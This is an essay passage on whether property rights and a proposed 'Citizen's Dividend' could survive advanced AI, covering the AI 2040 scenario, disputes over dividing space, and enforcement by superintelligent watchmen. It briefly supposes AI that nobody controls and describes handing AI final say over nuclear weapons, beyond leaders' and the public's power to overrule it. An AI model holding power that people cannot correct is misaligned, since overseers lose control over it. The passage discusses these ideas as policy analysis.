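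Some writers doubt that property would survive the arrival of AI far more capable than people. A share in a company has value because someone will enforce the owner's claim. An AI that nobody could control would have no particular reason to enforce such claims, and an AI loyal to one person might enforce only that person's. Even an AI that cared about people's welfare might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it was built.

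People could keep what they own today if AI systems kept obeying existing law. Most of the people who build and regulate these systems are well off and have an interest in preserving that law. Each large owner would also want the others to respect his property. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends keeping liberal institutions, including property rights and democratic government, through the transition. It points out that Marx foresaw falling wages and growing concentrations of power, but was wrong to conclude that capitalism had to be abolished. Wages are now far higher than in his time, inequality is lower and more people have political power.

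This is good evidence that liberal institutions can cope with enormous economic change. But it comes from a period when industry needed workers, so it is weaker evidence about people nobody employs.

Large owners might also protect one another's property without protecting anyone else's. Between about 1750 and 1850, the British Parliament passed some 4,000 Acts to enclose common land. Landowners took secure private plots. Villagers who could prove a legal right to the common usually got a small plot or some money, while those who had grazed a cow there only by custom often got nothing. Property rights grew stronger overall, but many poor families lost what they had lived on. A citizen with one inalienable share in an AI company would have a better claim than the villagers who relied on custom, but would still need someone powerful to uphold it.

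### A rich underclass in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, tries to combine many of these protections in one plan. The group, which also wrote *AI 2027*, describes the new scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond any human ability) until 2040. They monitor each other's chips and limit AI-run industry to special zones.

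Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Alexander, who wrote some of the material, summarises the plan. Companies must buy permits before they build robots or computing power in these zones, and the proceeds go to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". The dividend starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million two years later, adjusted for falling prices. It rises with the production of computing power, so it would keep pace with growth.

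Growiec and colleagues treat the permits as a capital tax combined with a basic income. The permits are harder to evade than most taxes because a company has to pay before it builds anything, but the machines still belong to a small group. The dividend would therefore last only as long as governments kept paying it. The treaty would do little to protect it, because Chinese inspectors could find a hidden American data centre but would have no reason to object if the US government halved its citizens' dividend.

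One reader of *AI 2040* objected that it never considers whether the American government would simply take over the AI companies, although politicians would have strong motives to do so. A takeover would give the same people control of the machines, the army and the dividend. *AI 2040* avoids such dangers by assuming that America makes wise choices throughout, helped by AI forecasters that show voters and politicians where bad policies would lead. This is reasonable in a guide to what a government should try, but it does not show what would happen under a bad government.

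The most disputed part concerns what happens after 2040, when people start to settle other galaxies. In the epilogue, people receive claims on resources in space, which they can trade for property on Earth. Those who were rich before AGI can buy other people's galaxies, and the resulting inequality lasts, though even the poorest are extremely rich by the standards of 2026. The authors present this inequality as a tolerable flaw in a very good outcome. Astral Codex Ten says they kept this material out of the main text for fear that policymakers in Washington would find it too strange.

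Critics replied that month that nobody should accept a permanent underclass, even a rich one. They argued that someone with a thousand galaxies might have enough energy to live a thousand times as long as someone with one, whereas a second mansion adds little to a person's happiness. If people expected a final division of wealth, they would also be tempted to grab what they could beforehand, even by cutting corners on safety. The critics proposed banning the sale of people's shares, or leaving most of space unclaimed so that later generations could divide it by some fairer process.

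The argument about lifespans depends on very speculative physics and on whether people would want such lives. The argument about incentives is stronger because it applies before anyone leaves Earth, and the plan itself raises concerns about people jockeying for position. Both proposed remedies have drawbacks. A ban on sales would stop people from trading stars they will never visit for things they want now, and later rounds of allocation would reward anyone who had made many copies of themselves in the meantime. The critics suggested counting a person and their copies as one person.

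Neither remedy settles who would enforce the result. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* explains why ordinary trust would work badly over such distances. Traders on Earth keep their promises partly because others would hear if they broke them, but that news might take millions of years to travel between galaxies. The essay takes up an idea from *AI 2040*'s supplement on space, to enforce property rights through a requirement on every probe sent to settle other stars. In Forethought's version, each probe would have to carry a superintelligent watchman.

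*AI 2040* proposes something similar on Earth. Once researchers are very sure that the most capable AI systems are trustworthy, governments give those systems the final say over nuclear weapons and other matters of survival. Elected leaders keep control of ordinary policy, but the systems would refuse to help any leader who attempted a coup.

Such an arrangement could hold even if the controllers changed their minds, because they would no longer command the force needed to break it. But the dividend is ordinary policy, so the AI would protect it only if people had insisted on that before the handover. They would also have to get the terms right the first time. Alaskans could at least vote for a new governor after 2016, but if no leader could overrule the AI, the public might not be able to either.
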